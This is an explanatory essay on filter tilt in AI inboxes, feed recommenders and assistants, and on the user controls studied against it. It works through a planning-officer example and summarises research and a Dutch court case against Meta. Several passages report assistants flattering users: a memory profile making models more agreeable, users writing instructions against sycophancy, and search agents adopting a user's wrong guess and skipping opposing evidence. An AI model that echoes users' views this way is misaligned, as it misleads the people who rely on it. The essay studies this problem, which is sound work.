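Suppose the planning officer's work account has an AI inbox. On Monday a highways engineer in her department writes that the junction by the school is unsafe and asks her to change the drawings before they go to the printer on Friday. He has criticised the lane from the start, and over the past year she has answered 2 of his 40 messages. She has answered 18 of 20 from an organiser at a cycling charity. One simple filter ranks messages by how often she has replied to the sender, and another by whether the text contains a deadline:

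| Message | Past replies to sender, in per cent | Rank by replies | Rank by deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: change the drawings by Friday | 5 | Low | High |
| Engineer: the junction is unsafe | 5 | Low | Low |
| Charity: approve our leaflet by Friday | 90 | High | High |
| Charity: thank you for your talk | 90 | High | Low |

The reply rule ranks a thank-you note above a warning about children's safety. The deadline rule ranks those two messages correctly and treats the engineer and the charity alike. But both rules rank the engineer's undated warning too low, and the deadline rule also ranks any sender who invents a deadline higher.

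A language model could do better than either rule, since it can identify a dangerous junction as important to a planner even if nobody mentions a date. But it could also summarise the engineer's note in a way that is no use to the planner. AI browsers' summaries of angry news articles were often less angry than the originals, and a summary such as "Feedback on the junction design" would similarly tone down the engineer's warning.

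Real products combine signals, so a lot depends on the weights. Suppose a filter scores each message as

score = *w* × reply rate + (1 − *w*) × deadline

where "deadline" is 1 if the message contains one and 0 if it doesn't. With *w* at 0.5, the engineer's dated note scores 0.525 and the charity's thank-you scores 0.45. With *w* at 0.6, the scores are 0.43 and 0.54, and the order reverses. The tipping point is about 0.54. Google's descriptions of AI Inbox mention both kinds of signal but no weights, so the officer couldn't work out from them which message she would see first.

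The reply rule can also keep a sender in the lower section indefinitely. Suppose she normally answers a fifth of the messages from another colleague, and the filter promotes anyone whose messages she answers more than 15 per cent of the time. One busy month she answers only a tenth of them, so the colleague's messages drop into the lower section, where she notices only half of them. Even when she goes back to answering a fifth of the messages she notices, that is only a tenth of all the messages sent, and the colleague stays below the threshold. The remedy that worked for the news app also works here: divide her replies by the number of messages she saw instead of the number that arrived.

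A reply rule tilts mail towards the user's views only if she replies more often to people who agree with her. That seems likely for many people, but it is a guess, and habits surely vary. The officer may ignore the engineer's emails because he copies her into everything, or because his desk is next to hers and she answers him aloud. Some people reply to criticism within minutes and put off answering compliments, and for them the same rule would promote their critics.

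### Missed messages and who looks for them

None of the experiments on feeds, chatbots and memory described so far involved email, so they don't show whether AI Inbox or its rivals favour congenial senders or views, or how often these products miss something important. The companies' help pages give no error rates. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* that Pulse would sometimes make unhelpful suggestions, such as tips for a project the user had already completed. Users can see and complain about such false alarms. The ratings Google collects on its to-dos and briefs also apply to items on the screen, so they are a poor way to learn about missed messages.

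Researchers could count misses in work mail by using the officer's duties as the standard, but few people will let them read a whole inbox. They could invent inboxes instead, but they would also have to invent the years of correspondence that a filter uses to infer who matters.

Testing for tilt would be easier. Researchers could set up one account whose owner has mostly answered supporters of the lane and another whose owner has mostly answered opponents, then send both the same new emails. The emails would come in pairs that differ only in the side they take, with the same length and deadline. The baseline would have to be an account that has answered both sides equally. The usual unpersonalised account may not work, because Google warns that AI Inbox may appear empty for people who haven't sent or received email recently. If a filter listed 50 per cent of the supportive emails and 35 per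 cent of the critical ones, researchers would need about 170 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap.

When a summary misses a message, the harm depends on whether people look below the summary. The writer at Droid Life opens Daily Brief every day to stay "on top of everything that flows through my inbox", but a short list of priorities can't guarantee that, and one enthusiast is weak evidence of how other people behave. The nearest measurement comes from the Washington Post's search page, where readers were less likely to open an article from the ordinary list of results when an AI answer appeared above it. People may be more careful with mail because they can owe the sender a reply.

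They also have an understandable reason to stop checking. In the officer's original example, her filter hid 80 of the day's 100 messages, including 2 that mattered. If she checks ten of the hidden messages at random each day, she will find nothing important about three days in four. After a few weeks, most people would probably decide that the filter works. With a better filter, she would find important messages even less often, so she is least likely to catch its mistakes when they are rare.

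Some design details make it harder to check later. When a user clicks "Mark all as read" on a topic in AI Inbox, Gmail also marks the underlying emails as read. The officer can then no longer see from the bold type that she never opened the engineer's note. Pulse deleted its cards after a day unless the user saved or engaged with them, though any emails it had drawn on stayed in the inbox.

### Why findings about political news may not carry over

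The experiments on feeds mostly found small effects on opinion. A single omission can do more damage in an inbox than in a feed, even if it doesn't change the officer's general opinion of cycle lanes. People in those experiments could also get political news elsewhere, but nobody will broadcast the engineer's note. If the officer's filter hides it, she may have no other way of learning about the junction before the drawings go to print.

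The opinions also differ. Most adults in the American experiments had presumably held their party loyalties for years, and a few weeks of altered posts were unlikely to shift them. The officer formed her view of this junction a few months ago, from a handful of drawings and conversations. One well-argued email might change it, so losing that email might matter. This is speculation, since the experiments did not look at people's opinions about their own work.

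On the other hand, a filter has less opportunity to favour a political side in an inbox. The companies' examples are mostly bills, appointments and deliveries, which aren't political. Ranking by engagement promoted hostile posts on social networks, but there is no obvious reason why a tool that looks for unpaid bills would promote hostile mail. A mail filter is more likely to favour familiar correspondents, which would favour the officer's opinions only if those correspondents happen to share them.

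Senders can also follow up when an email goes unanswered. A newspaper's editors don't notice when one reader misses a story, but the engineer will notice that he got no answer. If he emails again, the filter may rank the second email low for the same reason, so a phone call would work better. He may instead take the officer's silence for a decision and give up. She will then hear less criticism of the lane, even if she switches off the filter, because he has stopped writing to her about it.

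## What users can correct in a feed

User control is any way a user can deliberately change what a filter selects. The weakest control on a feed is a button for rejecting a single post, because each rejection adds only one signal to the user's profile. Sliders let users edit the profile directly. Choosing a different algorithm changes the rule that turns the profile into a ranking, and switching personalisation off removes the profile from the ranking.

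A control can work as intended and still make a feed more one-sided. The planning officer could use a "not interested" button to remove dull videos about bicycle repair, or everyone who opposes her cycle lane. The evidence on each control therefore has to cover both whether it changes the feed and whether people use it to make the feed more or less one-sided.

### Buttons that reject a post

When the officer rejects a video of a shopkeeper complaining about parking, her rejection doesn't indicate what she disliked. The recommender might show her fewer videos about parking, fewer about shops or fewer from that channel.

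Early evidence suggested that feedback buttons do little. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) drew on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own controls in the background, chosen at random. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "dislike" 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent.

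Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found that "not interested" worked best of all. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic. Each account then spent 40 rounds trying to clear the topic from its homepage with a single control. The topic's share of homepage recommendations changed as follows:

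| Share in per cent | "Not interested": before | After | "Don't recommend channel": before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 18 | 0 | 28 | 10 |
| Criticism of religion | 42 | 2 | 44 | 22 |
| American left | 28 | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| American right | 26 | 2 | 36 | 24 |

The average reduction was 88 per cent for "not interested" and 49 per cent for "don't recommend channel". Blocking a channel almost always removed that channel, but YouTube kept recommending others like it. Each percentage is based on only 50 recommendations, so the fall from 42 to 2 per cent was a fall from 21 videos to one. No control had a significant effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

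The two studies' results probably differ because of what the users did between clicks. The automated accounts only rejected videos on one topic. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube, and some may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. The 88 per cent is therefore closer to what a very persistent user can achieve, while the 11 per cent is closer to what people get from clicking now and then.

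From a survey of 300 American adults, Liu, Wu and Resnick estimated that 44 per cent of YouTube's adult users in the country did not know about "not interested" and 65 per cent did not know about "don't recommend channel". Among respondents who knew of "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 per cent had used it. They rated it less effective than blocking a channel, whereas the tests with automated accounts showed the opposite. This may be because people notice a missing channel more easily than a topic that appears less often.

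The newest audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), covers TikTok. The main difficulty was that two accounts never have quite the same past, so the researchers copied one account's viewing history into several new accounts, which could then behave differently from the same starting point. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in an unpersonalised feed.

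The researchers then ran fifteen trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. But TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many users may not find it.

In the last part of each trial, one account started watching the topic again while its twin continued to reject it. The topic returned in eleven of fifteen trials when the account had only skipped videos, and in five of fifteen when it had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which fits someone trying to give up gambling, but someone who has regained an interest in cooking would want the feed to respond. A recommender can't easily distinguish these two people, because both used the button to reject a topic and later watched it again.

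Findings like these also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got significantly different results. Small changes in how the simulated users behaved also changed the results.

Even a button that works every time can only remove things. It gives the officer a reasonable way to reject posts that the recommender was wrong to show her, but she can't use it to ask for an objection she was never shown.

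### Sliders for topics and viewpoints

The officer could use sliders to ask for more of something. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested sliders that showed people the political views a news recommender had inferred about them and let them change them. The experiment ran in late 2021, before the current generation of AI assistants, but it is a rare test of viewpoint controls on real people.

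The researchers used 40,000 American political articles on eleven topics, such as taxes, guns and immigration, each rated for political stance from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). The 102 participants, all of whom had voted in the 2020 election, first answered questions about their views and interests. They then read articles one at a time until they had voted 30 of them up or down, which took about an hour. Half could only vote on articles, while the other half also had two sliders for each topic, one for how much of it they wanted and one for the political stance of the articles.

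The system scored each article with this formula:

score = 0.4 × predicted liking + 0.6 × (interest match + stance match) / 2

Predicted liking is the probability that the user will vote for the article. The system estimated it from the article's words and updated the estimate after every vote. The two matches compare the user's profile with the article using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

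Suppose the officer uses a version with only three topics: the environment, taxes and health care. Her interests are 2, 2 and 1, and her stances are −2, −1 and +2. The −2 means she is strongly liberal on the environment. The system is scoring a conservative column that argues that cycle lanes do too little for the environment to justify their cost. The column covers only the environment, so its interest list is 1, 0, 0 and its stance list is +1, 0, 0.

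The interest match is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two interest lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 3 for hers and 1 for the column's, so the interest match is 2/3. The stance match is −2/3 because she and the columnist disagree, so the two matches cancel out. With a predicted liking of 0.5, the column scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. A liberal article on the same subject, with a predicted liking of 0.7, has interest and stance matches of 2/3 each and scores 0.68.

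She then moves the environment slider to the right because she wants to know what her opponents think, and the system changes her stance on that topic from −2 to +2. The column's stance match becomes +2/3 and its score rises to 0.60, while the liberal article's score falls to 0.28. Moving the slider once reversed a ranking that would have taken many votes to change, because predicted liking can contribute at most 0.4 to a score.

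To see which way people moved the system, the researchers compared the 200 top-ranked articles at the start and end of the session. Their measure of extremeness ignores which side an article is on, so −2 and +2 both count as 2 and a neutral article counts as 0. They divided participants into three equal groups according to how extreme their recommendations were at the start:

| Starting extremeness | Change with votes only | Change with sliders | p-value of the difference |
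|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.12 | +0.15 | 0.034 |
| Medium | −0.12 | −0.43 | 0.023 |
| High | −0.01 | −0.40 | 0.024 |
| Everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 | 0.103 |

People who started with fairly extreme articles used the sliders to move away from them. People who started with mild ones tended to move towards the extremes, though that increase was not significant on its own (p = 0.196). Liu, Shivaram and colleagues suggest that readers may be looking for a comfortable level of partisanship. Another possibility is that some people used the sliders to correct their results from the eleven-question opening questionnaire, moving outwards if those results were too moderate and inwards if they were too extreme.

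The average political stance also moved towards the centre with the sliders, by 0.29 points (p = 0.084), but hardly changed with votes alone. The sliders did not stop the recommendations from becoming less varied. Diversity, measured on a scale from 0 (all the articles share one stance) to 1 (they divide evenly among all five), fell by 0.16 in the group with votes only and by 0.17 in the group with sliders.

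A feed can become milder and less diverse at the same time. If half the articles score −2 and half score +2, extremeness is 2 and diversity is 0.43. If every article is neutral, both measures are 0. The second feed might be calmer, but a reader would learn less from it about what either side thinks.

These results are suggestive at best. The researchers compared the groups using one-sided tests, which halve the p-value, and none of the differences meets the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that they calculated to allow for multiple tests. The system also sent people to the sliders after every five articles and after three "down" votes in a row. A slider that people had to find for themselves would probably have less effect.

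Awareness rose, though perhaps not only because of the sliders. People who had them felt much better informed about how news recommenders work, but they rated their articles as politically diverse about as often as everyone else did. The clearest change was in the group without sliders, whose belief that they had seen diverse articles dropped substantially when the researchers showed them a chart of the stances they had been reading. A simple chart might therefore raise awareness as much as a panel of controls. People with sliders also enjoyed the system less, perhaps because the sliders took effort or led to less congenial articles.

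The mixed use of the sliders fits a distinction from Munson and Resnick's *Presenting Diverse Political Opinions* (2010). As Liu, Shivaram and colleagues describe that study, people rated lists containing different shares of articles they agreed with. Almost nobody was satisfied with a list they mostly disagreed with. When they agreed with most of the articles, some people became more satisfied and others did not. Munson and Resnick called the first group challenge-averse and the second diversity-seeking.

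A reader who wants to see diverse views can't easily express that through votes. If she votes for an opposing article because it was well argued, the system records only that she liked its words. A slider lets her ask for the other side directly, but it also lets a reader who dislikes being challenged remove the other side more thoroughly. Sliders therefore make a feed fit its user's intentions better, but they reduce one-sidedness only among people who want less of it. That is a success if people should see what they would endorse on reflection, though it can be a failure if feeds are judged by what citizens need.

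### Choosing the algorithm

A user who chooses between algorithms keeps her history but changes what the platform does with it. On X, for instance, the officer can switch between the ranked feed and a chronological one. A platform could also offer a ranking based on what users say they want, or one that deliberately mixes viewpoints.

Some platforms have no obvious alternative to algorithmic ranking. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that chronological order makes sense on Twitter, which began that way, but not on YouTube, Netflix or Google News. Few people would want YouTube to show them strangers' newest uploads first. On such platforms, users who choose an algorithm are choosing between rankings, and a designer has to set the criteria for each one.

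The effect of such a choice on people's views is largely unknown. The chronological-feed experiments assigned people to a feed, so they show how a feed affects people who did not choose it. People who do choose may pick a ranking that suits their existing views, as some participants did with the sliders. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by readers' stated preferences, most of the tweets from the other political side disappeared. Offering this ranking as an option would give users more control but could easily make their feeds more one-sided.

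A fairer test would offer the menu to a random half of a platform's users and then compare the feeds and opinions of everyone in both halves. The results would then include people who ignore the menu, who are likely to be the majority.

### Switching personalisation off

The strongest control, choosing a recommender that does not rely on profiling, is a legal right in the European Union. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer things such as a person's interests. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires platforms with over 45 million users in the EU to offer at least one version of their recommender without it. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), the right also covers personalised advertisements. Article 27(3) requires that users can easily reach and change their choice of recommender.

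In principle this option removes tilt completely, but what replaces the personalised feed varies. The Star's *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* (2023) reported that when TikTok introduced its version, the "For You" feed switched to videos that were popular locally and around the world, and other feeds showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. A feed of popular videos can still be one-sided. If most people in the officer's town like the cycle lane, the popular local videos will probably favour it too. A feed of followed accounts also reflects her earlier choices, including choices to follow accounts that a personalised feed showed her.

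The right does little for users if the setting doesn't last. On Facebook and Instagram, the feed went back to profiling whenever the user closed the app, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this in September 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that on 2 October the Amsterdam court found Meta in breach of both articles. The judges reasoned that moving to another section of an app is not a choice to be profiled again, and that having to opt out repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". They ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices after the app is closed and to make the option easy to find.

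Meta had told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them in three months, on 6 January 2026, though about 4 per cent of users could not see them until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order protects users only in the Netherlands, so users elsewhere, such as in Belgium, may still have to turn profiling off repeatedly.

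The case also shows the weakness of the audits that the DSA requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors, from the accounting firm EY, concluded that Facebook users could select their preferred recommender directly and easily. The court reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's home page. The auditors had established that the control existed but had not studied how people experience it.

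No platform appears to have published the share of its users who turn profiling off. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, did not seem to know the figure. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often users change their recommender settings, including switching to the version without profiling.

The nearest evidence concerns other optional settings. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examined internal company documents from American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. Adoption of safety tools such as break reminders, parental controls and screen-time limits was very low, often below 2 per cent of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use its optional break reminders. TikTok's managers at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no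 more than 5 per cent, which suggests that users were not entirely responsible for the low uptake.

Teenagers' reluctance to limit their own screen time is weak evidence of what adults do about their news. WIK's survey of 3,252 people in Germany, *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, is more encouraging. Some respondents did not know about the settings, but others used them on principle, and adjusting settings for advertising and content was common. However, people often gave up partway when they expected a change to have far-reaching consequences, which could deter them from switching off profiling in particular. Bits of Freedom argued that Meta's version without profiling looked quite different and lacked essential functions.

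An optional control can do little for a whole population if few people use it. Suppose a recommender has an average tilt of 10 percentage points, and 2 per cent of its users, with typical feeds, remove their own tilt by switching profiling off. The average falls to 9.8. If the people who switch it off are mainly those who already read widely, the average falls by even less. The option may still matter a great deal to the few who use it, but a regulator who wanted to reduce tilt for everyone would have to change the default.

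### Whether a determined user can get out

People can also try to change a feed through their behaviour, by seeking out unfamiliar material and hoping that the recommender follows. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* proposes a measure of how well this works. Its 200 simulated users went through eight rounds of retraining twice, once as explorers and once relying passively on the recommender. In each round,

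escape potential = categories shown to explorers / categories shown to passive users

and the final figure is the average over all rounds. If explorers see 12 kinds of film and passive users see 10, the escape potential is 1.2. A low figure means that effort makes little difference. The advantage over simply counting categories is that a narrow feed may reflect narrow tastes, whereas this ratio compares the same people with themselves.

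More accurate recommenders generally had lower escape potential. TiCoSeRec, which learns from the order of a user's choices, included the film a person watched next in its top 20 suggestions 26 per cent of the time, and its escape potential was 1.24. Random recommendation almost never included the right film and scored 1.35. The researchers suggest that systems like TiCoSeRec may give too much weight to recent behaviour and overlook longer-term interests.

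However, the score for random recommendation reveals a problem with the measure. A random system ignores what its users do, so exploring should make no difference and the ratio should be about 1. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the researchers also made explorers as active as possible and passive users as inactive as possible. Explorers may have come across more categories because they looked at more pages, in which case the escape potential would partly measure how long people browse.

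The paper's most surprising finding may have a similar cause. Escape potential fell slightly when the researchers replaced up to 30 per cent of the recommendations with random ones, and it returned to its original level only when about 70 per cent were random. They conclude that a little randomness does not help people escape. But the ratio can also fall because people no longer need to make an effort to find variety. If explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 10, for example, adding two random categories to everybody's feed lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 1.17, although both groups see more than before.

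The simulation used artificial users and covered films and books. Evidence about political material on a real platform is more encouraging. Liu, Wu and Resnick describe an audit by Haroon and colleagues in which automated accounts with politically slanted YouTube feeds got roughly balanced recommendations after watching mostly videos from the other side. In Liu, Wu and Resnick's own experiment, watching politically neutral news reduced the unwanted topic on the homepage by 38 per cent on average, less than half the effect of selecting "not interested".

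Rebalancing a feed this way takes far more work than pressing a button. Earlier research they cite suggests that YouTube's recommendations change noticeably only after at least ten minutes of watching. The officer would have to watch many videos opposing the cycle lane before YouTube recommended them, and she would first have to know they were missing.

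## What users can correct in an assistant

Users can correct an assistant in ordinary language, whereas a feed gives them buttons and sliders. The planning officer can ask for the best evidence against her cycle lane, or write a standing instruction to include such evidence in every answer. She can also read and delete what the assistant has stored about her, start a chat without memory, or ask which sources it found but didn't use. Researchers have tested some of these controls directly, but the evidence for others comes from experiments designed for another purpose.

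### Asking for opposing evidence

Leung and Urminsky's chatbot gave broader answers when they instructed it to cover several perspectives, so a similar instruction from a user would probably have a similar effect. An instruction is less certain to correct a search that started in the wrong direction.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with models that searched small collections of invented documents. Each question had one right answer, such as the name of an author. In some trials the user offered a wrong name as a guess and asked the model to check it. Compared with the same questions without a guess, this caused the following falls:

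| Fall in percentage points | Right answers | Searches that found opposing evidence | Trials in which the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models often failed to find the opposing evidence, perhaps because they used the guessed name as a search term. Qwen3-Next found it nearly as often as before but opened it much less often. GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

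Xiao and Yu then tested two additional instructions. The first was for the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. This raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30, but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often. The second was for the model to open at least one source for each answer it had seen, which hardly changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy.

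Asking an assistant to look for opposing evidence is therefore worth trying, but a user can't assume it worked just because the assistant consulted the other side. These tests were exploratory, and the documents were typically under 20 words long. The experiment also tested only whether a model recovers from a mistaken guess, which is a narrower ability than giving a balanced account of a question with no single right answer, such as "Do cycle lanes work?"

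Similar instructions also help with tasks other than search. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a task from human psychology. The solver tries to work out a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and learning whether each set fits. Somebody who suspects the rule is "even numbers in rising order" usually learns more from trying 1, 2, 3 than from 6, 8, 10. The models often proposed sets that fitted their own hypothesis. Instructions to counter this habit raised the average share of rules they discovered from 42 to 56 per cent.

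If the officer saves her instruction, it will also apply to questions where she wouldn't think to ask for the other side. Some people already do this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8 per cent of the user discussions it analysed concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy. One user reported that the assistant now pushed back and corrected factual errors. But these reports come from satisfied users, who can't easily tell whether an assistant has raised the best objection or a token one.

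### Reading, deleting and switching off memory

Users have good reason to check an assistant's memory, because they choose little of what goes into it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for fewer than 5 per cent of them. Dash and colleagues found a matching figure in a smaller sample, and only 25 of their 80 volunteers had ever asked for an update.

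Deleting a memory should remove its influence if the assistant stops supplying it to the model. Hagar's audit suggests that this influence can be large when the memory names a favourite publisher. But an account may hold several related notes. If ChatGPT has stored both that the officer supports the lane and that she trusts a cycling charity's reports, deleting the first note leaves the second. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, reports that companies usually only let users edit or disable memory and rarely show which memories the system derived from others.

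With a chat that has no memory, the user doesn't have to find every related note. Such a chat would have helped with the models that Jain and colleagues made more agreeable by adding a memory profile. But it doesn't change the wording of the question or whatever the model favours by default. If the shopkeeper opens a fresh chat and asks why cycle lanes fail, both can still slant the answer.

Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) didn't know of any tools for managing memory, and one imagined a temporary off switch like a browser's incognito window. Participants also wanted to see how memory influenced each answer, which a list of stored facts doesn't show. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators could require easy-to-find memory settings and set rules on how many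 clicks it takes to reach them.

Users could also keep an opinion out of memory. Dash and colleagues trained open models to predict what ChatGPT would store from a message and to suggest a rewording that avoids it. Over 94 per cent of the reworded messages no longer revealed the sensitive information but kept the meaning of the request. They designed the method to protect privacy, but it might also reduce tilt. If the shopkeeper asks for help with "a letter about parking outside my shop", the assistant has no opinion about the lane to store.

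Another approach is to keep the memories but tell the model to trust them less. Bensal and colleagues added a warning to Mem0's prompt that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, and told the model to judge questions as a neutral observer. This reduced sycophancy, though accuracy on a separate test of useful memory fell from 73.6 to 72.6 per cent. The officer could write a similar standing instruction, but nobody has shown that it works as well when a user writes it.

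### Telling a recommender what to show

Plain language can also control a feed. The officer might type, "Show me respectful posts by people who oppose the cycle lane." A language model could score every post against that request, but a large platform has far too many posts for this to be practical. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, solve the problem by doing most of the work in advance. They built their system for films:

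1. A language model invents requests that users might make, ranging from a ban on war films to a wish for something that would broaden their taste.
2. Another language model scores how well sampled films match each request. This produces 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers use the examples to train two faster models. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film's description. Multiplying the two lists, as in a standard recommender, gives approximately the score that the language model would have given.
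4. The system stores the list for every film. When a user makes a request, it computes one new list, compares it with all the stored ones, and combines the result with its usual prediction of engagement.

The basic formula is

score = predicted engagement + *w* × match with the request

where *w* sets how much the request counts. Suppose an opponent's article has a predicted engagement of 0.2 and a match of 0.9 with the officer's request, while a supporter's article has 0.7 and 0.1. With *w* at 0.5, the supporter's article wins by 0.75 to 0.65. With *w* at 1, the opponent's wins by 1.1 to 0.8. The tipping point is 0.625, so a platform could offer the officer a text box and still set *w* too low for her requests to matter. (In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined the films' positions in the two rankings instead of the raw scores, because this worked better.)

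Because the system compares a request with the whole catalogue, it can bring in items that the engagement ranking would never have shortlisted. Carroll and colleagues measured this effect in what they call a reachability experiment. They picked random pairs of users from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, and tried to make one user's top ten films resemble the other's. They first applied the best combination of genre and decade filters they could find. Then a language model simulating the user compared the current list with the target and wrote up to three requests, one at a time. The filters closed much of the gap between the lists, and the requests cut the remaining gap by about 30 per cent for pairs with similar tastes and by up to 45 per cent for pairs with less similar tastes.

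This shows that requests can change a feed substantially. However, the simulated user had access to the target list and could use it to identify what was missing, whereas the officer has no list of the articles she ought to be reading.

The researchers also tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for recommendations with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and written requests, in varying order. On seven-point scales, adding requests raised users' sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4, ease of expressing what they wanted from 3.2 to 6.2, and satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15 to 5 per cent. They marked 16 per cent of films as interesting with requests and 14 per cent without, which was not a detectable difference.

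These were film enthusiasts choosing among mostly well-known films, which the language models had probably encountered in training. News would be harder, because the system would have to judge articles published that morning. CTRL-Rec also can't yet handle requests about a feed as a whole, which is a serious gap for somebody worried about tilt. The officer can ask for opponents' articles, but she can't ask for them to make up half her feed.

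### Agents that work for the user

A platform would have to install CTRL-Rec itself, and it might prefer not to. *iAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead places an agent between the user and the platform. The agent reorders the platform's recommendations to suit the user's instructions before the user sees them. The paper presents the agent as a shield against recommenders that serve commercial goals. But its tests of echo-chamber effects used advertisements and popular items, so they don't show whether the agent widens the range of viewpoints.

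An agent that only reorders a list also can't restore what the platform left off it. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) addresses this by using the links to related items that many sites show on each item's page. The agent picks a promising item from the list, opens its page in the background, adds the related items to its pool, and repeats this up to eight times before choosing the final ten. In one test, the list had to contain five films from before 1990 and five from 1990 or later. Sato's agent achieved this for 68 per cent of 100 users, while the platform's list and iAgent's version of it never did. In a similar test with cheap and expensive household goods, the rates were 64 and 16 per cent.

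In these tests, iAgent had only the platform's ten items to work with, so it couldn't have beaten the platform. The comparison mainly confirms that reordering isn't enough. Sato suggests using the method to balance political news but did not test this. It could fail there if the platform's links from articles supporting the cycle lane lead only to more articles supporting it.

All these tools need the user to make a request, but people who are bored with their feed often don't have one in mind. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) built an assistant that offers help without being asked. After the user has scrolled past about 20 posts, it offers to describe the feed, for example as three-quarters food and fashion. It then gives a few options to click, such as more travel posts or a surprise, and changes the feed gradually, replacing 20 to 30 per cent of the posts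 at each refresh.

They compared it with an ordinary chat panel that used the same language model but waited for the user to speak. Each group had 14 people. In 15 minutes, those with the proactive assistant looked at an average of 7.4 categories of post, compared with 4.1 for those with the ordinary panel. Seven people with the ordinary panel didn't use it in the first five minutes. Four of them said afterwards that they hadn't known what to say, and three said they hadn't noticed the icon.

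The study used 320 posts on subjects such as skincare and pets, lasted one session, and measured variety of topic, so it provides no evidence about political views. Perceived control was about the same in both groups (5.1 and 4.9 out of 7), but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a loss of around half a point. Its most useful finding is probably that half of a willing group did not use a text box. A control that depends on the officer typing "show me the other side" may reach few of the people who would benefit.

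### Omissions that leave no trace

Most of these controls depend on users knowing what to ask for. That suggests a general argument against relying on them:

1. To correct an omission, a user has to notice it.
2. To notice it, the user needs some view of what was available.
3. A finished answer gives no such view.

If all three premises are true, the user of a finished answer cannot correct its omissions, however many controls the assistant has.

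Users can sometimes correct an omission they haven't noticed. A standing instruction to include opposing evidence may restore a study the officer never knew existed. But she has to anticipate what kind of information might be missing. If she asks for evidence that cycle lanes harm trade, she may still hear nothing about disabled drivers.

Random slots don't require her to anticipate anything. Suppose that each morning an assistant finds 50 documents about cycle lanes and uses five in a briefing. Nine of the other 45 are critical of lanes, and one of those nine describes a danger that also exists at her junction. If the assistant adds one unused document at random, she has a 2 per cent chance of seeing that warning that day and a 20 per cent chance of seeing some critical document. Over ten similar mornings, her chance of seeing at least one critical document is 89 per cent. Random slots are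 a poor way to recover a particular document, but they can show her that the assistant keeps leaving out the same kind of document.

People can also notice a gap without seeing what was available, by comparing an answer with what they expected. The officer knows that the highways engineer objects to her drawings, so a summary of objections that doesn't mention him will look wrong to her. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing medical notes with planted mistakes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This only helps people who know the subject, though, and people often consult an assistant because they don't.

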